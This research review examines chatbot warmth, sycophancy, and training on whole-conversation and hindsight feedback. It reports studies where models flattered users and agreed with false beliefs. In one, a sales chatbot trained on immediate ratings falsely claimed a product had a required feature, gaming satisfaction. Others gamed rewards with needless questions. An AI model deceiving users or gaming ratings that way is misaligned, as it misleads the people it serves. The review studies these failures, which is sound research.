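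The results for the assigned features do not show a consistent link between warmth and harm. At equal amounts of use, people with either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but the text replies were empathetic more often (47% of messages) than those of the expressive voice (43%) or the neutral one (29%). With longer daily use, the neutral voice was associated with less socializing and more problematic use than text.

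Even these comparisons are weaker than they look, because the assigned version affected how much time people spent, and adjusting for that time can distort the comparison between versions. People given the expressive voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, while people who typed used it for 4.4 minutes. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial, but every group used a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't rule out other causes, such as the season.

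The Replika trial did have a comparison group, which played word games instead of using a chatbot. After 21 days of at least 10 minutes a day, the two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. With about 78 people per group, the trial was probably too small to detect an effect below about 0.45 SD, so it rules out much less than Kirk and colleagues' trial does. It also doesn't isolate the effect of warmth, since Replika differs from word games in many other ways.

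On days 7 and 14, people using Replika expressed a stronger wish for company or support than the other group (about 1.9 against 1.5 on a 5-point scale), but the difference was gone by day 21. Those who saw Replika as more humanlike also said it had helped their relationships more, but their scores on the social health questionnaire were no higher. Asking users whether a companion has helped them may therefore produce more favorable results than measuring their social health.

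The Character.AI study covers a much longer period. Users who interacted more intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and this continued use was associated with lower well-being. The association was small. Through continued use, starting intensity one standard deviation above average was associated with well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically explained much of the association.

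Zhang and colleagues suggest that chatbot use may displace human contact. But they measured current chatbot use, time with other people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so people could equally have turned to chatbots after losing touch with friends. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants didn't answer the second survey, and the researchers could adjust for this only imperfectly.

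### Warmth and accuracy

Warmth could also harm users by making a chatbot's answers worse. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style while keeping their content. They trained five models, from a small Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

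Warmth training raised error rates by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points is higher than these averages. In one of the paper's examples, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathizes and agrees.

The researchers tested several other explanations:

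- **Training itself:** They trained three of the models on the same conversations with replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. Error rates changed by between +3 and −13 points, so these models did about as well as the originals or better.
- **Shorter replies:** The warm models wrote less, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors to 7.0 points.
- **General damage:** The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often.

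Asking the models to be warm in a system prompt, without any training, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth caused the declines. They trained three small models on a larger set of the same kind of conversations, with either the original replies or warm rewrites. A small Llama model scored 74% on a test of common misconceptions before training and 65% after training on either version. When they instead trained it on warm examples that resembled the test tasks, its score stayed at 74%. They attribute the declines to the mismatch between the training conversations and the tests.

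This is a good objection for small models, but it mostly doesn't affect the earlier result for larger ones, because the cold training there used models of 32 billion parameters and up. Shi and colleagues' own results also give some reason for concern. Training on the task-like warm examples lowered all three models' scores by 9 to 23 points on a test of whether a model's statements under pressure contradict the beliefs it otherwise expresses. Training on examples whose tone suited the task gave all three models higher scores than the warm examples did, but those examples also included firm replies to mistaken users, so tone may not explain the whole difference.

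Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models to use "validating language" as well as empathy and informality, so their experiment doesn't show that sympathy alone makes a model less accurate. Kirk and colleagues' results also suggest that warmth and validation overlap. At steering settings between −1 and 1, sycophancy rose with friendliness, while most benchmark scores stayed within 2 to 5% of normal. Developers could try training models on examples of people who are both kind and frank, such as skilled therapists, as Ibrahim and colleagues suggest.

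### Where warmth seems to help

There is fairly good evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness in the short term. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, measured how lonely people felt before and after a conversation. An AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person and more than watching YouTube videos. In a week-long study, it continued to reduce loneliness from day to day. Another experiment compared an empathetic companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a very limited chatbot. Feeling heard explained the reduction in loneliness better than the chatbot's conversational ability did.

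This is consistent with the month-long trial, in which friendlier conversations also temporarily improved people's mood. Someone can feel less lonely after each evening's chat but be as lonely at the end of the month as at the start.

A trial at the University of British Columbia (UBC) found that chatting with a supportive chatbot did not reduce loneliness even after two weeks. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that 296 first-semester students spent a few minutes each day texting a random fellow student, chatting with the chatbot, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. The chatbot did no better than the journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, though a fellow student can also become a friend.

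Chatbots with a more specific purpose may do better. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a six-week study in which college students given a wellness companion improved in emotional and general well-being relative to students without it. That comparison can't separate the effect of the companion's warmth from the effect of its exercises or advice.

*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) varied the empathy shown by a WhatsApp coach that encouraged exercise. Over six weeks, 13 people tried three versions. The most empathetic detected remarks such as "I could have done better" and responded as a health professional might. Another was instructed not to show empathy, and the third showed the usual level of empathy of the underlying model, GPT-4o.

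Participants had trouble telling the versions apart and often rated the one without empathy as more engaging and useful. Yet their intention to follow the coach's advice and their confidence in their ability to exercise rose significantly faster with the most empathetic version. More empathy was also associated with a larger average increase in daily steps. If this holds up, ratings can understate the value of warmth as well as overstate it. The study had only 13 people, each trying several versions, so it justifies little more than a larger trial.

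The strongest evidence that warmth has no lasting benefit comes from adults in the general population who spent a few minutes a day with chatbots that imitate friendship. It doesn't cover coaching chatbots that respond kindly to a missed run, or people in acute distress. For people who seek out companion apps and use them heavily, the evidence is more worrying but mostly correlational.

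## Judging the whole conversation

A rater who compares single replies has to guess how the rest of the conversation will go. Researchers can instead let the conversation continue and score the reply by what follows. To do this well, they need several continuations from the same point. A language model usually plays the user, because a person would remember the earlier continuations.

### Scoring a reply by its continuations

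Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a reply in four steps:

1. The assistant writes a candidate reply to the user's latest message.
2. GPT-4o-mini, playing the user, answers it, and the two continue for up to two more exchanges. The simulated user has a goal, such as a particular finished article, which the assistant can't see.
3. The researchers score the resulting conversation.
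4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have three continuations, and give the reply the average score.

If h is the conversation so far, m the reply, f₁ to f₃ the continuations and g the user's goal, the reply's score is

(1/3) × [R(h, m, f₁ | g) + R(h, m, f₂ | g) + R(h, m, f₃ | g)]

and each conversation's score is

R = S − min(λ × tokens, 1) + I

Here S measures success at the task, "tokens" counts the text the user has to read and write, and I is an AI judge's rating of interactivity from 0 to 1. For code and mathematics λ was 0.0005, so every 100 tokens lowered the score by 0.05 points. The penalty stops growing at 2,000 tokens, so padding beyond that doesn't lower the score further. Developers can then train on the scores much as they would on ratings, treating the higher-scoring of two replies as "chosen".

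Suppose someone asks for a speech for their father's birthday. Reply A is a complete, sentimental speech, and reply B asks whether the speech should be funny or serious. A rater who sees only these two replies will probably pick the speech. The table gives invented scores for three continuations of each reply, with λ set to 0.0005.

| What happens next | Task success | Tokens | Interactivity | Score |
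|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the user likes the speech | 0.9 | 600 | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| A: the user wanted jokes and gets one rewrite | 0.6 | 1,200 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| A: the user gets two rewrites | 0.5 | 1,600 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| B: the user says "funny" and likes the speech | 0.9 | 700 | 0.6 | 1.15 |
| B: the user says "funny" and mostly likes the speech | 0.8 | 700 | 0.6 | 1.05 |
| B: the user says "funny" but still needs one rewrite | 0.6 | 1,200 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

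Over three turns, the question scores higher, averaging 0.93 to the speech's 0.50. Wu and colleagues show a similar reversal with a request for code that splits a text file into words. One reply supplied code at once, with extra processing the user hadn't asked for, and the other asked about the details first. The immediate code was rated more helpful, but the questions had a clearly higher score based on continuations.

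The formula can also reward a useless question. If the user had asked for a funny speech from the start, reply A would score 1.00 every time. Asking anyway would lose 0.05 points for 100 extra tokens but gain 0.2 for interactivity, for a score of 1.15. Without the interactivity rating, the immediate speech would score 0.60 and asking first would score 0.55.

### Better results and more needless questions

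Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and tested it with simulated users. They compared it with the original model, both with and without an instruction to ask questions. They measured success by similarity to a target article for documents, passing tests for code, and a correct solution for mathematics.

| Original → instructed → trained | Documents | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
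| Task success | 32.2 → 35.0 → 36.8 | 9.3% → 11.0% → 13.0% | 11.0% → 12.5% → 16.5% |
| Tokens the assistant wrote | 2,490 → 2,180 → 2,000 | 1,590 → 1,510 → 1,310 | 3,400 → 2,900 → 2,370 |
| Interactivity, out of 100 | 46 → 62 → 92 | 22 → 34 → 52 | 44 → 46 → 60 |

The trained model did best on every measure, although it still failed most of the coding and mathematics problems. Its largest gains were in interactivity, which the training rewarded directly. Looking ahead seemed to matter, since the same three-part reward worked less well on document tasks when it covered only the immediate reply.

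The researchers also had 201 people write a blog post, story or personal statement with one of the three versions, over at least eight turns. People with the trained model took 10.4% less time than those with the original and 15.6% less than those with the instructed version. They were also more likely to rate their document at least 9 out of 10 (56.9%, against 39.3% for the original). Ratings of the original model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, a decline the researchers would have missed if they had collected ratings only for its first reply. But the participants judged their own documents, so the study doesn't show whether other readers would also prefer those written with the trained model.

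The training also made the model ask needless questions. On a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. The published rubric for interactivity may help explain this, because it gives top marks to an assistant that is very engaging and "asks all relevant questions". Later researchers have tried to avoid this problem. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a reward for programming assistants that penalizes low-quality questions, and the resulting model asked fewer, more relevant ones. *InfoPO* (2026) checks whether models raise their reward by asking generic questions such as "Could you tell me more?"

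### Did each user get the right answer?

For factual questions, researchers can check whether a clarifying question leads to the answer each user wanted. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, used this check to label training pairs. Suppose two simulated users ask who won Wimbledon last year, one meaning the men's title and the other the women's. Naming the men's champion satisfies one of them and scores 0.5. Asking which title they mean scores 1 if the model then gives both users the right name. If the model can correctly name only the men's champion, asking also scores 0.5, and the method breaks the tie in favor of the direct answer.

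The researchers trained three small models that always asked a question before answering. The scores below, out of 100, measure how well the final answers matched the ones the simulated users expected.

| Source of the preference labels | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (example questions only) | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Reward model trained on single-turn ratings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
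| Simulated later turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

This is fairly direct evidence that single-turn ratings are a poor measure of which clarifying questions are useful. Learning when to ask was harder. A version of Llama 2 that could either answer or ask a clarifying question chose to ask 56% of the time. Its choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices at the same rate. It was somewhat better at recognizing clear questions that it could answer correctly.

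Asking clarifying questions also improved the answers to unambiguous questions, which is a little suspicious because the simulated users knew the answers they were looking for. Zhang and colleagues discarded any user reply that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still have included hints that a real person, who doesn't know the answer, couldn't give.

### Choosing between finished conversations

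Another approach is to show a judge two finished conversations and ask which is better. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, train on such choices. For each possible reply y, their method estimates a value Q(y), the chance that the finished conversation will beat another one by the current model, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Each round of training then changes the probability of the reply according to

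new(y) ∝ start(y)^(αη) × current(y)^(1 − αη) × exp(η × Q(y))

where α sets the strength of the penalty and η the size of the step. This is the same kind of exponential reweighting as in single-turn training, except that Q depends on how the conversation ends.

The researchers tested the method on an AI teacher explaining school topics to a simulated student, with the language model Gemini Ultra as judge. The judge preferred the teacher trained on whole conversations to one trained on single-turn ratings in 72% of comparisons for a 770-million-parameter model and 95% for a three-billion-parameter model. But the judge's instructions described a good lesson by qualities "other than whether the student was able to understand the topic", such as clarity and enthusiasm, so a teacher could win even if the student learned nothing.

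Shani and colleagues also report a less encouraging result for methods that score single replies by their continuations. They trained one teacher on pairs of replies that the judge had labeled after seeing simulated continuations, and another on pairs it had labeled by guessing the replies' effect. The first teacher won only 48.5% of comparisons with the second. The researchers suggest that estimates based on continuations go out of date as training changes how the model would continue the conversation.

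### When users don't know what they want

A clarifying question is useful only if the user can answer it. Someone who wants an essay in "a different tone" may not know which tone until they see one they like. In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a simulated user whose preferences form a tree from general to specific, such as a poem about an animal, then a pet, then a cat. The simulated user can ask only for preferences it has already discovered, and it discovers the next one when a reply shows an example of it or asks specifically about it. Each reply earns one point for each newly discovered preference, minus a length penalty of at most one point.

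In story writing, the model trained by Wu and colleagues uncovered slightly fewer of these preferences than the original Llama model (37.3% against 38.2%) because it kept asking questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. Kim and colleagues reached 42.4% with the same Llama model. Qwen3 8B, a newer model, uncovered 45.2% with their training, compared with 39.0% with suitable instructions. The trained version also used about a third less text.

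The evidence from people is weaker. In a study with 75 participants, 84% of those who used the trained model rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model. Each version had about 25 users, so the difference is one person. Some participants said the trained model had anticipated what they wanted, but others found its options "overwhelming", which the simulated users apparently didn't.

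In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) hid some of the details in descriptions of images and rewarded a model for the share it recovered by questioning a simulated user, who sometimes ran out of patience. A question raised the reward only if it helped recover a detail. In a preregistered study of 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained model helped participants match a reference image significantly better, with fewer questions and in less time. But the participants had an image to match, so they could answer questions that the essay writer could not.

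### Which features would it penalize?

The evidence for judging the whole conversation is strongest for the problem of chatbots answering too soon. In experiments with both simulated users and people, models trained on later turns asked more useful questions and got better results.

Unnecessary length also fell in several experiments, partly because the rewards penalized it. When Kim and colleagues removed the length penalty, conversations grew only slightly longer, which suggests that getting to the right result sooner shortens conversations even without a penalty. Extra options help users who are still working out what they want, but they take time to read.

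There is no direct evidence on closing offers, only reasoning. If a teaser and the extra turn it prompts add 60 tokens to the conversation, Wu and colleagues' formula for code subtracts only 0.03 points. Their interactivity rubric has three levels, and if these are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, moving up one level offsets the penalty for 1,000 tokens. A teaser that the judge mistook for engagement would therefore raise the reward, while a method that scored only the result would not reward the teaser itself.

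Whole-conversation scores would probably also miss much of the harm from misplaced confidence. When a reference solution exists, a wrong answer lowers the score, however confident it sounds. Without one, a confident mistake can end the conversation quickly and leave the user satisfied. Researchers could catch more of these mistakes by extending the simulation until the user acts on the advice. The scores can also miss effects on learning. The mathematics score above measures whether the final solution was right, not whether the user could solve the next problem alone.

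Flattery doesn't necessarily add turns or tokens to a conversation. In the three-week trial described earlier, people kept rating sycophantic conversations more highly, which is experimental evidence that satisfaction with a whole conversation favors flattery, although the researchers didn't train a chatbot on those ratings. Practical tasks may be different. One person who wrote with the original model in Wu and colleagues' study complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Criticism can improve a blog post, and a score for the finished post could reflect that, but there is no target article for scoring a conversation about a family quarrel.

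Flattery may become more effective over more turns. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots encourage one-sided emotional attachment, cites a mathematical model by Chandra and colleagues in which sustained sycophancy can lead even an ideally rational user into delusion. Developers can measure flattery across a conversation if they test for it specifically. In *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns, Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 67 to 72% of the scenarios and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed 38 to 42%, depending on which of three models played the user.

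Whether the method would favor warmth depends on what people are asked to rate. In the month-long trial, people rated friendlier versions as more engaging but no more helpful, and the gap in engagement shrank over time. Rewarding engagement would therefore encourage warmth, as training for return visits might, while rewarding helpfulness might leave warmth about the same. This too is an inference from people's ratings, not the result of training a chatbot on them.

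### Simulated users are too easy

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers of an airline or online shop, then gave the same 165 tasks to 31 simulated users. The same AI agent served both groups, and it succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, which tended to volunteer more information and complain less. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and only 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of people's messages.

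Simulated users also rate conversations more highly than people do, in GPT-5.1's case by 18% of the scale overall. Using an automatic check of the outcome instead wouldn't solve the problem. People judged about 71% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and a third of those that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) likewise found a large gap between real users and 24 simulated ones in coding and writing.

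Training an assistant with an unrealistic simulated user may barely improve it for real people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained one assistant with a model instructed to act as a user, as most such work does, and another with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages. The first assistant's score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when it was tested with the simulated user it had trained with. But when 283 people compared pairs of assistants, the first beat the untrained version only 50.6% of the time, while the second beat it 58.1% of the time. Using a larger model to act as the user made no significant difference.

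Those participants chose between two replies at every turn, so the human test consisted of single-turn ratings. Some said they chose a reply because its letter was slightly longer or because it had bold headings. The win rates may therefore reflect some of the same biases that training on whole conversations is supposed to avoid.

Real users also leave things out. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deleted about 40% of the sentences in simulated users' replies before the assistant saw them. On one customer service test, this cut a trained model's success rate from 53.9% to 41.2%. On another test, prompting models to ask for missing information made them ask five times as often after a reply with deletions, but changed their success rate by less than two percentage points.

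### Crediting one turn

A good score for a conversation doesn't show which replies deserve the credit. Bao and colleagues point out that a common training method gives a turn that asks for a missing date the same credit as one that repeats a failed search. Wu and colleagues reduce this problem by trying different replies at the same point in a conversation, so that any difference in the scores comes from the reply or from chance. This takes a lot of computation, since scoring one reply can require six further exchanges, and chance can still affect the result with three continuations. In the birthday example, if only one continuation were drawn at random for each reply, the sentimental speech would win one time in nine.

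As a remedy, Bao and colleagues have the assistant keep a private record of what it knows and what is missing. They then compare turns from different conversations that reached the same situation. On a test with heavy deletions, this raised a small model's success rate from 72.0% to 76.8%.

Other researchers give credit according to how the user reacts. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) uses the simulated user's reaction to judge the assistant's preceding turn, alongside the final result. *EIBench* (2026), which covers emotional conversations, adds a training reward for each turn that leaves the simulated user less upset or more willing to engage. Such rewards can show which turn helped, but they have some of the same problems as rating single replies. For example, someone who learns that their café won't earn enough to cover the rent will probably be more upset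 after that turn.

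## Ratings given after the outcome is known

The would-be café owner may resent the bad news that evening and be grateful for it a year later. Outcome-based feedback is meant to collect the later judgment. Few developers can wait a year for a rating, so researchers have simulated the outcome, revealed it early, or asked people again after a few days or weeks.

### A forecast that the reply can change

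In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a customer who needs a television with 8K resolution and wants to spend as little as possible. Option A ($1,860) and Option C ($1,438) both have 8K. Option B costs $1,010, but its description doesn't give the resolution. The shop's chatbot can see these details, but the customer can't. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that B had 8K, and the customer, played by another language model, bought it.

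The researchers score each decision by its value to the customer, which they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something without the required feature scores −1. Otherwise the score is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so C scores 1 and A scores 1,438/1,860, or 0.77.

An immediate rating depends on how the customer expects the purchase to turn out. Let s stand for the facts about the products, z for the customer's state of mind after the conversation, and U(s, z) for the utility the customer can expect from acting on z if the facts are s. The foresight value is

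Σ b(s | z) × U(s, z)

where b(s | z) is the probability the customer gives to s after the conversation. The hindsight value is

Σ P(s) × U(s, z)

where P(s) comes from a separate model of the world that hasn't seen the conversation. Both formulas contain U(s, z), because a reply should influence what the customer buys. But in the foresight value, the reply also influences how likely the customer thinks a good result is.

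Suppose the false claim leaves the customer 95% sure that B has 8K, when only one in ten televisions with an unlisted resolution really does. The foresight value of buying B is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1), or 0.90. Its hindsight value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1), or −0.80. An honest reply that recommends C has a foresight value of about 0.9 too, and the customer who hears the false claim also expects to save $428, so the false reply may well get the better rating. In hindsight the honest reply is far ahead, at 0.97. (It falls just short of 1 because B might have turned out to be suitable and cheaper.)

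Even an inaccurate world model can remove the incentive to deceive. If it wrongly predicts that cheap televisions never have 8K, training will favor recommending expensive ones, but the chatbot still gains nothing by lying about a television's resolution. This protection fails if the simulator bases the resolution on what the chatbot said in the conversation. It is also incomplete, because the rater remembers the conversation and may rate a charming assistant more leniently even if it recommended the wrong television.

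Ratings given in hindsight must also come late enough to capture later effects. One step is enough for a television's resolution, but other outcomes can take longer to appear. Liang and colleagues discount later benefits by a factor γ (gamma) per step, and prove that stopping after N steps can distort the comparison between two assistants by at most a fraction γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference. If γ is 0.99 per day, a three-week follow-up could miss up to 80% of that difference, and getting that limit below 10% takes about 230 days.

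### Satisfied customers with the wrong television

Liang and colleagues trained small models to advise customers in three simulated settings: a shop, a restaurant guide and an online course platform. Each setting had ten categories, such as laptops, Italian restaurants or data science courses. In every conversation the customer had three options with eight features each, and any feature could be present, absent or unspecified.

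Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model, played the customers. It consulted two competing chatbots, made its choices, and gave a preference between the two services. Under immediate feedback, it gave that preference straight after choosing. Under "partial hindsight", it was first told whether its purchase met the requirement. Each setting produced 10,000 training pairs. The table gives results for Llama 2 7B in the shop, with satisfaction and utility both scored from −1 to 1.

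| Feedback used in training | Training method | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Immediate | DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Partial hindsight | PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight | DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by the assistant's own small model | PPO | 0.49 | 0.12 |

As training on immediate feedback went on, satisfaction rose and utility fell. The lowest possible utility is −1, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of these highly satisfied customers had bought something unsuitable and would have done better to buy nothing. When training used hindsight feedback instead, satisfaction and utility rose together. The restaurant and course settings showed the same pattern with Llama 3 8B.

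*Machine Bullshit*, a follow-up that used the same shop data, measured how often Llama 3 8B said a product had a requested feature. After training on immediate satisfaction, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the feature was unspecified and from 11.8% to 67.9% when it was absent. Tests of what the model treated as likely suggest that its claims to customers had mostly stopped depending on the facts, not that it had become confused about the products.

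### Two ratings a few minutes apart

The customers in these simulations were language models, so Liang and colleagues also tested two versions of Llama 3 8B on 200 people. One version was trained on immediate feedback and the other on partial hindsight. Each of the ten shopping scenarios had ten participants per version. Participants received a requirement, asked the chatbot about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

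| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings differ by 0.05 points, which could easily be due to chance with 100 people per version, so a developer who had only those ratings would have seen no clear difference. The hindsight ratings differ by more than a point, and nearly three times as many people regretted their decision with the first version as with the second.

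People's immediate ratings were also significantly correlated with true utility for the version trained on hindsight, but not for the other version. When the chatbot told the truth, people could judge fairly well right away how well they had done. So immediate ratings may be less misleading for an assistant that is already honest, though it would be risky to keep training on them for that reason.

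This is the clearest experimental evidence that hindsight can improve a chatbot's advice, but it is narrow. Language models supplied all the training ratings. Liang and colleagues checked these against people's ratings in ten scenarios, with 30 people in each, and the model's preferred shop matched the majority's every time. That is encouraging, but a model that matched the majority only 75% of the time would match all ten about once in 18 tries. The trained models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and a larger model might be either more honest or more persuasive.

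The outcome was also unusually simple. Participants learned a fact from a product table, in a study that took about five minutes and involved none of their own money. A real buyer might find that the 8K television is too wide for the alcove, or that there is hardly anything to watch in 8K. The researchers acknowledge that outcomes with several stages would need more elaborate simulations.

### Asking again when an email arrives

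For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues built BITE, a browser extension that uses real events to time a second round of ratings. BITE detects conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about subjects such as shopping, travel and homework, and asks the user to rate them on the spot. It then monitors the user's Gmail. When an email on the same subject shares enough words with the conversation, BITE shows the user the old exchange and asks for new ratings. For example, someone who planned a holiday with ChatGPT might get the second questionnaire when the hotel confirmation arrives.

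Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, of which 71 got both sets of ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Among the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 fell and 8 rose. Relevance ratings changed more often, with 36 falling and 18 rising.

One participant emailed colleagues about a workplace policy, fully confident in ChatGPT's account of it. When a colleague replied that the policy had been repealed, the participant lowered the rating. An immediate rating couldn't have reflected the error, because the participant still believed the answer. Later feedback can also raise the rating of advice that seemed doubtful at first. Another participant discussed a school project with the chatbot, then read several papers and rated its reply higher.

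The study shows very little beyond such cases. Only one of the five qualities, trust, showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and testing five unrelated qualities would produce at least one such result by chance about 23% of the time. All 29 changes in clarity ratings were downward, but the decline was not significant (p = 0.068). The usual approximation for the test gives that p-value when four people's averages all fall, so the 29 changes may have come from four participants. More than two-thirds of the recorded conversations were about homework, so they provide little evidence about holidays or purchases.

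The researchers also had no comparison group that rated replies again without a related email. Ratings could have fallen because of the outcome, because people had had time to think, or because being asked twice made them suspicious. One participant said the repeated questions had drawn attention to how affirming the chatbot was. Even a matching email doesn't prove that the user followed the advice. Gebreegziabher and colleagues present BITE as a way of collecting such data, and eight people are enough to show that the method can work.

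### Following the advice without feeling better

Researchers can also measure how people are doing without asking them to judge the chatbot. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 UK adults to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either a hobby or a personal problem involving health, careers or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The hobby group had also received advice, and 59.5% said they had followed it. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice.

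The researchers combined ten questionnaires, on topics such as mood, anxiety, sleep and social life, into a single well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group. At the follow-up, the two groups scored about the same (difference −0.02, 95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). Giving the chatbot personal details about the user made people a little more likely to follow its advice and slightly better off than those who got impersonal advice, but no better off than the hobby group.

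The trial shows that the fact that most people followed the advice is poor evidence that it improved their lives, and that a team can check for improvement by waiting three weeks. It doesn't show that the advice was worthless. A better job application might take months to lead to a job, and sorting out a pension may never affect anyone's sleep. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

Luettgau and colleagues also asked participants: "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" People who had followed the advice answered about one point higher on a 5-point scale than people who hadn't, and their well-being scores had improved more. But people who followed advice about hobbies were just as positive as those who followed advice on personal problems, and their well-being had improved at least as much. Without that comparison, a company could reasonably have concluded from these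 answers that its advice on personal problems was working.

People who were ready to make changes may have been more likely both to take advice and to feel better, whatever the advice was. Some may also have told the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Users who give ratings afterward know what happened, but they still have to guess what would have happened without the advice. A comparison group can show this for the average user, but not for any particular user.

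### Why developers rarely have this feedback

The most obvious obstacle is delay. By the time someone knows whether a data science course led to a job, the developer will probably have replaced the model that recommended the course. The feedback can still help train the next model, but only if that model gives similar advice.

Raters can instead be asked to think further ahead, which takes much less effort than collecting ratings after the outcome is known. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), people chose between a model's original replies to personal questions and replies from a version trained to act less like an oracle. They normally picked the less oracular reply 46% of the time, but people whose instructions gave them self-discovery as a long-term goal picked it 53% of the time. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), participants ranked the same six replies twice,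 first by what the person asking would most want right away and then by what would help in the longer run. Such questions might reduce the appeal of flattery, but raters still have to predict the outcome, so a reply that misleads them about a television, for example, will mislead them even when they are thinking about the long run.

Real outcomes mostly happen outside the chat, so collecting them raises privacy problems. BITE has to read the user's email to find out about a hotel booking. It keeps the user's browsing history on their own computer and asks permission to share only the part between the conversation and the email. Three of the eight participants, who had all volunteered to install the extension, wanted finer control, such as approving individual web addresses. Ordinary users may refuse to share their data more often, particularly after conversations about debt or illness, where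 the outcome matters most.

Many follow-ups will therefore be missing. BITE got second ratings for only 39% of the conversations it recorded, partly because it can't track what people do in person or on their phones. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of their participants, but paid them at least £18 an hour for the second session.

Missing replies to a follow-up distort the measured failure rate most when the outcome affects who replies. Suppose advice fails 20 users out of 100. If half of those 20 reply and a tenth of the other 80 do, the developer hears from 10 unhappy users and 8 happy ones, and measures a failure rate of 56% instead of 20%. If disappointed users leave without replying, the measured rate is too low. Reminders and payments help, as does following up persistently with users from a small random sample of conversations.

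Luck also affects these ratings. A faulty battery, for example, can spoil the rating of good laptop advice. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, points out that feedback based only on results reinforces a lucky success as much as a well-founded one. It proposes comparing the result with the agent's prediction, which also distinguishes an overconfident failure from one the agent expected.

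Luck averages out with enough data. If one piece of advice works 70% of the time and another 50%, and each is tried once, the worse one will do better 15% of the time and the two will tie half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, a developer needs about 93 results for each piece of advice. At BITE's rate of follow-up, that means starting with nearly 240 conversations for each, all on much the same question.

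Simulation avoids most of these obstacles. It takes minutes, doesn't require users' email addresses, and can repeat the same decision a hundred times to average out luck. It works well for advice about televisions because the simulator can look up the answer. It is less reliable for advice about apologizing to a sister, because the model has to predict her reaction from one side's account of the quarrel. For personal advice, developers may therefore have to choose between unreliable simulations and real outcomes that are hard to collect.

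### What users find out, and what they don't

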